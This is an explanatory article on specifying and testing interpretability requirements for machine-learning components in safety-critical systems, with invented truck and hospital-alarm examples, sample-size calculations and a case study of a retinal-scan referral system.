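# Interpretability requirements for machine learning in safety-critical systems: how to specify and test them

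## Why a safety-critical system may need an interpretable model

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as flight controls, an infusion pump or car brakes. Engineers now build machine learning into such systems. A machine-learning component is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In a hospital, it may estimate the probability that an X-ray shows a tumour, and a radiologist then decides what to do. In an automated car, it may detect pedestrians in camera images and send their positions to the software that controls the brakes, without a person reviewing them first.

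The people who approve, use or investigate safety-critical systems often want to understand the machine-learning model inside. An interpretability requirement specifies what a named group of people must be able to understand about the model, under which conditions, and how someone will check that they can. Whether a system needs such a requirement depends on how else its engineers can show that it is safe.

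### How engineers argue that a system is safe

A hazard is a situation that puts people at risk, such as an alarm that stays silent while a patient's breathing fails. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Where the risk is too high, engineers write a safety requirement, which states what the system must do (or never do) to make the hazard rarer or its consequences milder. Verification checks that the system meets its written requirement, and validation checks that the requirement serves the real need. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) describes these as building the system right and building the right system. The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

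With ordinary software, a reviewer can trace a hazard to a requirement, a design and particular lines of code, and can check which requirement any line serves. This isn't possible with a neural network, because its developers choose the training data, the structure of the network and a measure of error, and an optimisation procedure then sets the parameters, often millions of them. No line of code defines a pedestrian, so the reviewer has no definition to check against the requirement. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) warn in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that what the model learned may therefore differ from what its designers wanted without anyone noticing. They cite an analysis of automotive safety practice by Salay and colleagues, in which about 40% of the software safety methods did not apply to machine-learning models.

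Engineers can partly make up for the missing specification by specifying the training data instead, for instance by requiring it to cover every type of road junction in the country where the car will drive. They can also split the task among several smaller models, or measure the error rate on data that the model has not seen. None of these methods fully replaces a specification of the model, and the requirements for the whole system are often incomplete too. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as the "specification bottleneck", in which safety requirements for systems that learn are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unwritten expectations. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, give the example of a model that may mistake a life-size picture of a person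 on the side of a bus for a pedestrian. A requirement to detect pedestrians is unlikely to mention such pictures.

### What understanding adds to testing

The best-known argument for interpretability is that tests cannot cover every way a system may fail. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that nobody can list all the failure scenarios for a complex task. If people can see the reasons behind a system's outputs, they can at least judge whether those reasons are sound, including in cases the tests missed. Jia and colleagues describe the same approach in medicine, where clinicians can compare the factors a model relies on with clinical knowledge when nobody has stated the requirements explicitly.

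Bojarski and colleagues, whose work Mohseni and colleagues summarise, ran such a check on a network they had trained to steer a car from camera images. They used a method that marks the parts of the image that most influence the output, and the marks fell on lanes, road edges and parked vehicles. If the marks had fallen on the trees behind the road, a reviewer would have had good reason to worry, even if every test drive had gone well.

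Not every safety-critical system needs an interpretable model. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that aircraft collision avoidance can do without explanations because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and validated the solution in real use. They also distinguish incompleteness from ordinary uncertainty, such as the error in a position estimate, which engineers can calculate and design around. The case for interpretability is strongest where failure is serious and nobody can calculate how much the tests miss.

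There is less agreement on how far a safety case can rely on explanations. Mohseni and colleagues found that designers mostly used interpretability methods to improve their networks, seldom to support a safety assessment, and that nobody had proved the methods complete enough to trace a design requirement through a model. McDermid and colleagues expect explanations to play a larger role because they doubt that machine learning will ever be tested as rigorously as conventional software must be. Jia and colleagues conclude that the methods are valuable but cannot assure safety by themselves. Present evidence seems to support that conclusion, so a safety case should use explanations to supplement test results rather than replace them.

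### Transparent models and post-hoc explanations

A model can be interpretable in two quite different ways. Take an invented alarm for a hospital ward, with thresholds chosen only for illustration. It is a decision tree with three rules:

1. If the patient's blood oxygen is below 90%, sound the alarm.
2. Otherwise, if the patient takes more than 25 breaths a minute, sound the alarm.
3. Otherwise, stay silent.

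This is a transparent model, one simple enough for its audience to follow directly. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, suggest testing whether a person could take the inputs and arrive at the same outputs as the model in reasonable time. A nurse could do this here in seconds. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) adds that transparency may concern the entire model, its individual parts or the algorithm that trained it. People may understand one of these without understanding the others.

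Now suppose the hospital replaces the tree with a neural network that reads forty measurements. Nobody can work through the network by hand, but the hospital can get a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. One popular method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), makes many slightly altered copies of one patient's measurements and records the network's output for each copy. It then fits a much simpler model, such as a weighted sum, to those outputs. The weights are the explanation, and for the patient in bed 12 they might show that fast breathing raised the alarm score most, that a quick pulse raised it a little, and that a normal oxygen reading lowered it.

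The tree needs no second model to explain it, whereas the list for bed 12 comes from a stand-in model that may not match the network. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually does. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) stress that in general nobody can know where a post-hoc explanation is wrong, or how badly, without probing the model case by case, and that a user may be unable to tell a faithful explanation from one that merely fits. If a service robot takes a surprising route and its owner asks why, they think a plausible explanation is enough, meaning one that matches what a person would expect. They consider the difference vital for correcting faults, predicting the behaviour of a critical system or holding someone to account.

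Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes further and argues that developers should build interpretable models from the start for high-stakes decisions. McDermid and colleagues disagree, arguing that simple models are less powerful and may perform too poorly at the system's task. For example, an interpretable pedestrian detector that misses more pedestrians does not improve safety. Much of the dispute is about whether a simple model performs as well on the given task. Rudin thinks it could in a number of applications and gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision.

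A model's transparency always depends on who is reading it. Jia and colleagues caution that even model types considered simple, such as decision trees and linear models, become hard to read when they have more inputs than a person can grasp. Sheh and Monteath observe that anyone can print all the weights and activations of a neural network. The printout is perfectly accurate but useless to nearly everybody.

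### Local and global explanations

A local explanation, such as the list for bed 12, accounts for one output. A global explanation, such as the three rules taken together, accounts for the whole model's behaviour. The tree also provides local explanations. For example, the alarm sounded because the patient took 28 breaths a minute and the limit is 25.

The neural network needs separate local and global explanations. A global explanation would require something like a second decision tree, fitted to the network's outputs across all kinds of patients, and that tree would be an approximation for every patient. McDermid and colleagues note that local methods are far more common than global ones for complex models. A developer with a complex model and a deadline is therefore likely to offer local explanations, whether or not they provide the evidence the safety case needs.

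### What the words mean

Authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently, and some of their definitions contradict each other. Ward and Habli use "interpretability" as the umbrella term and call a model "explainable" when post-hoc methods account for it. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) describes a common division in which only models that are understandable in themselves are interpretable, and explainability covers the post-hoc methods. Jia and colleagues treat interpretability as a facet of explainability, and explainability as a component of transparency. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026), Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues say that interpretability gives insight into the data and explainability gives insight into the model. The forty-input network with its LIME lists is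 therefore interpretable in Ward and Habli's usage but only explainable under the division in the meta-survey.

Here, interpretability means the degree to which a stated audience can understand how a model works or why it gave an output. It includes what many sources call explainability. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) adopts a similar definition from Miller, the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision. The definition used here also covers how the model works and requires the audience to be stated.

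### Preventing harm and investigating it

Ward and Habli give two safety reasons for wanting to understand a model: to predict and prevent harmful outputs, and to find out what went wrong and why after a harmful output occurs. Which matters more depends on the project. In *Interpretability requirements*, a guidance page from the University of York's programme on assuring autonomous systems, Ward contrasts a project that must be able to explain accidents for legal reasons with one in which no accident is permissible, so predicting the model's behaviour comes first.

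The ward alarm shows why the two purposes call for different explanations. If a patient deteriorates one night while the neural network is in use and the alarm stays silent, the investigator has to explain one output for one patient at one moment, so a local explanation is suitable. It might show that a normal oxygen reading had outweighed fast breathing. The patient's notes would then show that a mask was delivering extra oxygen, which kept the reading normal while the lungs were failing. A counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the output, could show how much lower the oxygen reading would have had to be for the alarm to sound. Both explanations require someone to have kept the inputs and the exact version of the model.

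A safety assessor who examines the same alarm before the hospital installs it needs to know for which patients it will not sound. A global explanation can show this for future patients, which local explanations for a hundred test patients cannot do, so the assessor can find a hazard before anyone is hurt. Anyone who reads the three-rule tree can see within a minute that no rule accounts for extra oxygen, and that a patient on an oxygen mask who takes 24 breaths a minute will get no alarm.

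McDermid and colleagues match explanations to audiences. A regulator who approves a system before deployment gets global explanations of the model. An accident investigator gets local explanations of the prediction, and also global ones because investigators must also recommend how to prevent a repeat. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A heat map, an overlay marking the image regions that most influenced the output, may show which parts of the turtle were responsible. The people in charge would also want to know how training produced that response, since this may suggest where else the system will make the same mistake. For that they need a record of the training data, which a heat map does not provide.

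### Why nobody can test "the model shall be interpretable"

Suppose the hospital's contract for the alarm contains only that sentence. The supplier delivers the neural network with a LIME list beside every alarm and says the requirement is met. The safety assessor, who wanted to know in advance when the alarm would stay silent, says it is not. Both readings fit the contract, because the sentence doesn't specify an audience or whether that audience must understand one output or the model. It also lacks an acceptance criterion, the measure and threshold that decide whether a requirement is met. A requirement that the alarm sound within five seconds has both, so the assessor can test it with a stopwatch.

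Vonderhaar and colleagues call interpretability, as the literature defines it, "an immeasurable requirement", meaning that no one can confirm that a model meets it. Nine years earlier, Doshi-Velez and Kim described two habits behind this problem. Researchers either showed that a system was useful in some application and inferred that it must be interpretable, or declared a class of models interpretable and then optimised within the class. According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, both habits rest on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Under the second habit, a tester who accepts all decision trees as interpretable must pass a tree with three thousand rules as well as one with three.

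Standards also leave much unspecified. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi et al. (2026) looked for clauses that demand explanatory evidence in four published safety standards and guidance documents that apply to automated driving. One of these documents, ISO/PAS 8800:2024, treats explainability as a safety-related property in its own right. But the documents describe outcomes without prescribing methods, and Priyadershi et al. had to make their own interpretive choices before they could turn the clauses into testable criteria.

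## How to write an interpretability requirement that can be tested

Suppose a haulage company orders trucks with a turning assistant, a machine-learning component that watches the side of the truck through cameras and warns the driver when a cyclist or pedestrian is in the way of a turn. This example and its figures below are invented. The specification says "the turning assistant shall explain its warnings", which has the same defects as the hospital's contract. To repair this requirement, an engineer has to tie it to a hazard, specify what it leaves open, choose a way to check it, and decide how many successful checks are enough.

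### Tying the requirement to a hazard

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component. Engineers allocate some of the whole system's safety requirements to the component, then translate those into requirements they can measure on the model. For example, a car's vision component may have to identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. For the model, this becomes a requirement that no box it draws around a pedestrian in the image is more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian.

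Hawkins and colleagues always require a model to meet requirements for performance and robustness, which is its ability to handle inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. They treat interpretability as a "soft constraint" that may decide whether people accept the component, and they count it as a safety requirement only if engineers can link it clearly to a safety outcome.

This condition rules out some popular reasons for wanting explanations. "Drivers will trust the assistant more" does not meet it, because extra trust makes the truck safer only when the assistant is right. A better reason is that a driver who hears a buzzer but doesn't know where the cyclist is may check the wrong mirror first, and at 15 km/h the truck moves about four metres in every second of searching. This reason links a lack of understanding to an injury, and the engineer can use it to work out what the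 driver needs to understand (where the cyclist is) and roughly how fast.

A requirement without such a link can stay in the specification for usability or because customers want it, but it should not serve as evidence in the safety case.

The hazard analysis should also cover harm caused by the explanation itself. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith warn in *Explainable software systems* (2022) that developers often overlook the negative effects of explainability on other qualities of a system. For example, two lines of text on a dashboard screen may explain a warning well but draw the driver's eyes away from the mirror. Hawkins and colleagues also want engineers to account for automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output, whenever a human serves as the fallback.

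Beyond this condition, the AMLAS guidance gives little help with interpretability. Its model safety argument has worked-out branches for performance and robustness but only a placeholder for other kinds of requirement, so engineers have to write the interpretability branch themselves.

### Filling in the template

In requirements engineering, the discipline of finding out and writing down what a system must do, Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) set out to unify the different things people mean when they demand explainability, in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) restates the resulting definition: an explanation of some matter X is information that, when someone processes it in context C, makes any representative of target group G understand X with respect to aspect Y.

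For the turning assistant, X is a warning, G is truck drivers, and C is a slow turn in traffic. Y, what the driver should understand about the warning, is easy to forget and matters most. It could be the cyclist's position, the detector's confidence, or the pixels the detector responded to, but only the cyclist's position helps the driver deal with the hazard.

The definition has no pass mark, but Bersani, Camilli and colleagues add one in *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*. They write a requirement as Q ≥ ε, where Q measures the explanation's quality and ε is a threshold set by the people who will receive the explanation. In their example, a hospital robot and a nurse compete for the same medical kit, and the robot's software explains to the nurse what decides who gets there first. The nurse rates a sample of explanations from 1 to 5, and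 the system passes if the average is at least, say, 4.

The form of this condition is right, but the example measure is poor for safety. A rating measures how satisfied the nurse is, and a plausible explanation that misdescribes the software could still be rated 5. Averages also hide failures, since nine ratings of 5 and one of 1 average 4.6. For a safety requirement, it is better to measure what people can do after they receive the explanation, such as whether they can point to the cyclist.

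With these additions, a requirement fits into one sentence with eight slots:

> When [trigger], the component shall show [audience] [what is explained] as [format] within [time limit], so that [measure] reaches [threshold] under [test conditions].

If a slot is left empty, a supplier can comply without helping anyone. Without a specified trigger, the supplier can put the explanation in a menu that the driver opens after parking. Without a specified audience, the engineers who built the display can test it on themselves, and they will find it easy to read. The test conditions also need to be specified, because a display that drivers read easily in a quiet office may be useless at night in the rain. The specification should state the hazard beside the requirement, though not as one of its slots, so that a later reader can see why the time limit is 1.5 seconds and not ten.

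Leue and colleagues distil nine general requirements for systems that explain themselves, and several help fill the slots. Timing covers whether the explanation arrives before, during or after the event, and scope covers whether it is local or global. They also define a good explanation as one that is correct and measurably helps its audience understand. A team has to check these two properties separately, because drivers may perfectly understand a display that shows the wrong side of the truck.

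Their standard of correctness is too strict for most machine learning. They require an explanation to be deducible from "provably correct" models of the system and its context, and they eventually make provable correctness part of their definition of an explanation. This may work for their running example, a coffee machine, because engineers designed its behaviour and can model it. But nobody has a provably correct model of what a large neural network learned from its training images, so the requirement for such a network has to set a measurable level of fidelity instead.

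### Choosing how to check it

Systems engineers generally check requirements by one of four methods:

- Inspection: someone examines the product or its documents without running it, for instance to see whether the event log has a field for the model version.
- Analysis: someone calculates or proves the result, for instance by adding up the delays between camera and display.
- Demonstration: someone operates the system and observes that it does what it should, usually with little or no measurement.
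- Test: someone operates the system under controlled conditions, measures the result and compares it with the threshold.

The wording of a requirement largely determines how it can be verified. Inspection can establish whether a record exists, but a requirement that 95% of drivers understand the display has to be tested with drivers. A supplier may well offer a demonstration instead, in which a trained employee reads the display correctly in front of the customer, but this does not show how many drivers would understand it.

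A test also needs people and a task, and these choices limit what the test can show. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation: application-grounded, human-grounded and functionally-grounded.

Application-grounded evaluation has real users perform the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses or truck drivers making turns. It measures how well they do the job, for instance how many of the model's errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow a shortened version of the task if experts have little time. They recommend comparing the system's explanations with explanations written by people, which shows how much a good explanation could help. Only this level of evaluation can show directly that an explanation improves the outcome named in the safety case. Researchers have run such trials with clinicians, but these trials are slow and expensive, and some tasks are too dangerous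 to test with real people.

In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified version of the real task, and they need not be experts. Testers may show them two explanations and ask which is better, or ask for a simulation. In a forward simulation, the person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a counterfactual simulation, the person says what would have to change in the input to change the output. An engineer learns far more from the two simulations than from the choice between explanations, which measures preference. Someone who can predict when the ward alarm will stay silent has understood the alarm, even if it should have sounded. But success with volunteers at a desk does not establish that a nurse could make the same predictions at the end of a night shift.

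Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A program computes a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of rules in a decision tree, and compares it with a limit. This is cheap and repeatable, so suppliers will like it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or the proxy, or when a method is immature or an experiment would be unethical. They list which proxies suit which applications as an open problem. Without that earlier validation, a requirement such as "no more than ten rules" can be tested, but passing the test doesn't show that people can understand the tree.

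### How many passes are enough

The threshold should come from the hazard. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing acceptable levels of risk on the performance of an existing system, published standards, and the judgement of experts and users. If 80% of drivers already find the cyclist within 1.5 seconds with a plain buzzer and good mirrors, a display that 80% can read in that time probably adds little. Hawkins and colleagues also caution against relying on one measure, since a system can meet its criteria and still behave in ways nobody intended. For example, a display could reach 95% because it is so large that it covers the picture from the mirror camera.

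Once there is a threshold, the engineer needs a sample size. The simplest plan is to run a fixed number of trials and accept the component only if every trial succeeds. Suppose the true share of drivers who can read the display is *p*. A randomly chosen driver then passes with probability *p*, and if the trials are independent, *n* drivers all pass with probability *p*ⁿ.

Let *p* be the threshold, 0.95. A display at or below the threshold passes the whole test with a probability of at most 0.95ⁿ, and the engineer wants this to be no more than some small number α, usually 0.05. Setting *p*ⁿ = α and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(*p*) = ln(α), and therefore

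*n* = ln(α) / ln(*p*)

For α = 0.05 and *p* = 0.95 the result is 58.4, so 59 passes without a failure support the claim "at least 95%" at 95% confidence. The claim "at least 99%" needs 299 at the same confidence. At this confidence level, a display that misses the threshold would pass the whole test at most one time in twenty. This is a property of the test procedure and does not mean that this particular display has a 95% chance of meeting the threshold.

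By the same formula, a single successful demonstration (*n* = 1) supports only the claim that at least 5% of drivers can read the display.

The rule can reject a supplier's component even when it meets the threshold. For example, a display that 97% of drivers can read meets a 95% threshold but has only about a one-in-six chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure. The last column below gives the true success rate a component needs for a 90% chance of passing.

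| Claim, at 95% confidence | Passes needed, with no failures | True rate for a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 | 99.25% |
| At least 90% | 29 | 99.64% |
| At least 95% | 59 | 99.82% |
| At least 99% | 299 | 99.96% |

A team that expects occasional failures should plan for them, and it has to do so before the first trial. If it allows one failure, it needs 93 trials to support "at least 95%". A team that plans for 59 trials, sees a failure at number 40, and then switches to 93 has given a poor display two chances to pass and can no longer claim 95% confidence.

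Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose twelve drivers each respond to five warnings, and all sixty responses are right. Sixty independent passes would be enough for the 95% claim, but a driver who misreads the display once will probably misread it again, so the five responses from one person aren't five separate pieces of evidence. In the worst case, each driver counts as only one trial, and twelve passes support a claim of no more than "at least 78%". The same problem arises if a team replays 299 warnings from one junction on one sunny afternoon. The trials also have to be a fair sample of the drivers and conditions in the requirement. If day and night trials are mixed, the result holds for the mixture, and a claim about night driving alone needs 59 passes at night.

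Guessing also weakens the result. Suppose the driver only has to say "left" or "right", and drivers who do not understand the display guess. Half of those guesses will be correct, so a 95% success rate could mean that only 90% of drivers understood the display. With four possible answers, it could mean that about 93% did.

### The turning assistant, rewritten

"The turning assistant shall explain its warnings" fails partly because it doesn't distinguish between people with different needs. The driver has a second or two to take in an explanation, a developer wants to know why the model misses certain cyclists, and an investigator needs an explanation after a collision. Each needs a separate requirement. The table shows the slots filled in for all three, with invented values.

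| | Driver | Developer | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The driver checks the wrong mirror after a warning | A blind spot in the model reaches the road because developers misdiagnose it | A fault stays in other trucks because nobody found the cause of a collision |
| Trigger | A warning during a turn below 20 km/h | A batch of missed cyclists in test recordings | A collision during a turn |
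| What is explained | Which of four zones beside the truck the road user is in | Which parts of each image lowered the detection score | Which stage failed: camera, detector, warning logic or display |
| Format | A lit segment on an outline of the truck | A heat map for each missed cyclist | A time-stamped record of every stage's input and output, with the model version |
| Time limit | 1.5 seconds of viewing | One hour per batch | One working day |
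| Measure | The driver names the right zone | The developer names the cause that the misses share | The investigator names the stage that failed |
| Threshold, at 95% confidence | 95% of drivers | 80% of developers | 90% of failures |
| Test conditions | Simulator, a mix of day, dusk and night, standard briefing | Developers who did not train the model, with a cause planted by another team | Faults injected on a test rig, no help from the manufacturer |
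| Check | Test with 59 drivers, one warning each, no failures | Test with 14 developers, no failures | Inspection of the record, then a test with 29 injected faults, no failures |

In the driver's test, the simulator screen goes blank after 1.5 seconds and the driver names the zone. This tests whether drivers understand the display, but not whether the display matches the detector's output. The specification therefore also needs a fidelity requirement: in at least 99% of warnings, the lit zone shall be the one in which the detector placed the road user. A program can check this without human participants by replaying 299 recorded warnings from separate turns and comparing the lit zone with the detector's log.

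The system could meet both requirements without making the truck any safer, because naming a zone isn't the same as braking in time. Checking whether it improves safety is part of validation, for which Hawkins and colleagues mention expert review and simulation. The team could have drivers complete whole turns in the simulator, some with the display and some with only the buzzer, and count the collisions.

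In the developer's test, another team plants a fault in the model, for example by training a version on images in which every cyclist wears a reflective vest, so that it misses cyclists in dark coats. The developer gets images of thirty missed cyclists with their heat maps and has to find the cause. The 80% threshold is low because few companies can spare the 59 developers needed to test a higher one. A developer might notice the dark coats without looking at the heat maps, so a second group should work from the images alone. If that group does equally well, the requirement is met but the heat maps did not help.

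The choice of output format can make an investigator's requirement impossible to meet. For automated driving, Priyadershi et al. asked whether a method's type of output could contain the evidence a safety standard requires, however well the method was implemented. Their criteria for incident investigation include locating the fault and telling a root cause from a symptom. They considered SHAP, a popular method that scores how much each input contributed to an output. It produces a ranked list, which doesn't show what caused what. In one driving-model failure they studied, the actual cause was a change in brightness, which SHAP ranked eighth.

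Priyadershi et al. favour causal graphs for this purpose but acknowledge two caveats. Their criteria assess only the type of output, so a graph with wrong arrows would meet them as well as a correct one. They also chose to read "causal" in the standards in a strict mathematical sense, and a looser reading would favour no particular method. Their check on format is useful even to someone who rejects the strict reading. To meet the investigator's requirement above, for example, the record has to show the stages in order so that the investigator can tell which one failed, and a heat map of the last camera frame cannot show this.

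### Function or quality?

Requirements engineers usually separate functional requirements, which state what a system does, from non-functional ones, which state how well it does it or what constraints it must meet. Köhl and colleagues treat explainability as non-functional, like usability or security, and hope that it can one day be certified. Chazette and colleagues agree, and add that engineers have to translate such a quality into concrete functions and then evaluate how those functions affect it. In their example, the goal of a comfortable home becomes a function that dims the lights when the resident is tired.

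Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2024), in *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement*, argue the rival view that explainability is an essential function, though it is not usually treated as one. They combine the perspectives of lawyers, end users and machine-learning engineers in one taxonomy. An engineer could sympathise with their view because a team can build, schedule and test a function, whereas a quality that everyone supports in general is easy to postpone.

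The driver's requirement suggests that a specification needs both a function and a quality. Lighting a segment on the display is a function, which a programmer can readily implement. That 95% of drivers can read it in 1.5 seconds is a quality. An illegible display would comply with a contract that specified only the function, and the programmer would have to guess what to build if it specified only the quality. Vonderhaar and colleagues combine the two in another way, by breaking an interpretability requirement down into functional requirements on provenance and verifying those. This makes verification much easier, but someone still has to support the claim that the functions are enough for understanding.

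The label seems to matter less. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (Habiba, Mauser and colleagues, 2026), which Bogner and Wagner also co-wrote, again calls explainability a non-functional requirement.

### Two attempts in practice

That paper reports how eight practitioners at Daimler Truck tried to write explainability requirements for the Active Side Guard Assist, a real system much like the invented one. The participants used established techniques and said aloud what they were thinking. They first gathered requirements through interviews, brainstorming or an analysis of the user's tasks, and the researchers and participants merged the results into one document. New groups then specified the requirements in structured sentences, use case diagrams or graphs of how goals depend on one another. Finally, all eight participants tried to validate the requirements.

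Before writing any requirements, the participants had no shared idea of what an explanation was, and in the brainstorming sessions they drifted towards familiar topics such as performance. In the specification step, they used structured sentences to write detailed descriptions but did not know how to make them measurable, and the use case diagrams lacked acceptance criteria. This left little to validate against, and many validation discussions turned to whether the wording was clear instead of whether an explanation would help a user. Those who checked the requirements against the law struggled with its abstract terms and had no legal expert to ask.

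Habiba and colleagues conclude that ambiguity from the first step carried through to the last. This fits the order of work above, in which the audience and the hazard come before any wording. It does not prove that a template would have helped, because nobody in the study used one. The findings are preliminary and come from one company. The participants were engineers and researchers, and did not include truck drivers or accident investigators, who could have said what a driver needs to know at a junction.

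*From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste et al., 2026) provides a guideline for wording explainability requirements. The researchers collected 24 candidate properties of a well-written requirement from publications and from interviews with three developers. They dropped three that overlapped with others or didn't concern wording, then asked practitioners to rate the rest in a survey, which 20 people completed. The final guideline has ten properties, each with an instruction: unambiguity, clarity, understandability, verifiability, readability, structuredness, singularity, objectivity, terminological clarity and completeness. For verifiability, the writer should specify measurable criteria such as times, counts or percentages, and for singularity, the writer should split a requirement that has several goals.

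The list omits correctness, although it was among the properties respondents most often put in their top five. Obaidi and colleagues left it out because nobody can judge from the text alone whether a requirement matches what its stakeholders need. They excluded audience orientation for the same reason. These omissions are reasonable in a guide to wording, but they leave a large gap for safety. The requirement "During a warning, the display shall show the driver the detector's confidence as a percentage within 0.5 seconds" is clear, singular and easy to verify, but meeting it would not help any driver find a cyclist.

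They also built a tool that uses the language model GPT-4o-mini to draft a requirement from a description of what users don't understand, check it against the ten properties and suggest revisions. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time fell from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds (23.5%). The difference was only just statistically significant in the main analysis, and since everyone wrote by hand first, some of the gain may be due to practice. The participants had the guideline in both conditions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the guideline improves requirements.

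Eighteen software developers then compared the results and found no significant difference in how well the requirements were written or how much they would help with implementation. With so few raters, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

The tasks came from reviews of consumer apps, where a bad requirement annoys a customer. No one in the study had to trace a requirement to a hazard or defend a threshold to an assessor, which takes far longer than two minutes. Even on these tasks, the tool wrote a requirement for explanations to make a mathematics app "easier to understand". The requirement did not specify which parts of the app were hard to understand, when the explanations should appear, or how to test whether they worked.

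## Retinal scans and ventilator weaning: arguing that a model is interpretable enough

A system can pass the test for a requirement and still leave an assessor unconvinced. Even if all 59 drivers in a test read the turning assistant's display correctly, someone still has to argue that the display shows drivers what they need to know about the hazard, that they will see it in time, and that it reflects what the detector found. In 2020, Ward and Habli at the University of York published a reusable template for this kind of argument and tried it on a system that the AI laboratory DeepMind had built to read eye scans.

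### The York argument pattern

Ward and Habli draw the argument as a diagram in goal-structuring notation. Steps of reasoning ("strategies") break a claim (a "goal") into smaller claims, until evidence (a "solution") directly supports each one. Notes at the side give the context, and curly brackets mark what a project has to fill in.

The top claim is that the {ML model} is sufficiently {interpretable} in the intended {context}. The model can be a whole system or one part of it. "Interpretable" must be replaced with a more specific term, such as "locally explainable", and the context consists of a setting, a time and an audience. Three claims support the top one: the team has chosen the right method, it delivers the results in the right context, and it presents them in the right format.

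The claim about method is that the method provides the right type of interpretability and is faithful enough to the model. Ward and Habli warn that even a highly faithful explanation can mislead. Citing Lakkaraju and Bastani, they note that post-hoc methods don't capture causes, provide no way to choose between several equally faithful explanations, and may give very different results after a small change to the input.

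They say less about the evidence. They want a team to evaluate whether explanations are faithful, relevant and satisfying to the people who receive them, but they set no thresholds. The last column below therefore lists a suggested check for each claim.

| Claim | What the team has to show | A check that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Right method: type | The method explains the output, or the model, as the top claim requires | Inspection of what the method produces |
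| Right method: fidelity | The explanation matches what the model does | Test of the explanation against the model's behaviour |
| Right time | The explanation arrives when people need it, without intruding | Timed test in realistic use |
| Right setting | People can get the explanation where they work | Demonstration in the clinic or vehicle |
| Right audience | The people who get the explanation are the ones who need it | Review against the hazard analysis |
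| Right format | The audience understands the explanation | Test with members of that audience |

Much of this also appears in the sentence template for requirements. The pattern adds the reasoning that connects the parts, so an assessor can see which claim fails when a piece of evidence is weak. But the word "sufficiently" in the top claim has no meaning until the project gives it a measure and a threshold, and the pattern can look complete without either.

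### From scan to tissue map to referral

Optical coherence tomography uses near-infrared light to take a three-dimensional picture of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that reads such scans from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. For each patient, it proposes one of four referrals: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only.

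The system uses two kinds of neural network. A segmentation network produces a tissue map by labelling every point in the scan with one of 15 classes, which cover normal anatomy, signs of disease and image faults. A classification network then uses the map to produce the referral and probabilities for ten further diagnoses.

To train the segmentation network, eye specialists outlined tissues by hand in 877 scans, marking only about three of the 128 slices in each. The classification network learned from the maps that the segmentation network made of 14,884 scans. Because parts of a scan can be ambiguous, the team trained five copies of each network. Each scan yields five maps, each classifier processes all five, and the system averages the 25 results.

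De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 patients whose scans they had not used to develop it. They worked out each patient's correct referral from later medical records, which showed how the illness had turned out. Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same scans.

The system chose the wrong referral for 55 patients (5.5%), but it never recommended observation only for a patient who needed an urgent referral. When the eight experts had only the scan, the best two were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8% of patients, which was not significantly different from the system, and the other six did significantly worse than the system. When the experts also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of them performed about as well as the system.

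Ward and Habli assumed that the system would have been just as accurate without the intermediate map. De Fauw and colleagues had checked this by training a similar network to go straight from scan to referral, and its error rate was also 5.5%.

The map also made a later repair much easier. On scans from 116 patients taken with another manufacturer's scanner, the error rate rose to 46.6%. The team retrained the segmentation network with 152 additional hand-marked scans, leaving the classification network unchanged, and the error rate fell to 3.4% (four patients).

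### What is faithful by definition

In Ward and Habli's version of the argument for this system, "interpretable" means that the whole system's logic is transparent. The audience is the retinal clinicians, who get the map in the clinic with every prediction. The method is the system's structure, which follows the order in which clinicians work, first identifying the tissues and then diagnosing. Ward and Habli call this method faithful "by definition" because the interpretation is the system's logic itself.

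They are right about the structure, because the classification network receives only the maps as information about the patient. Whatever leads to an urgent referral must therefore be in them. If none of the five maps shows fluid, the system cannot have based its referral on fluid it detected elsewhere in the scan. A heat map does not guarantee this, because the network it describes had access to the whole image.

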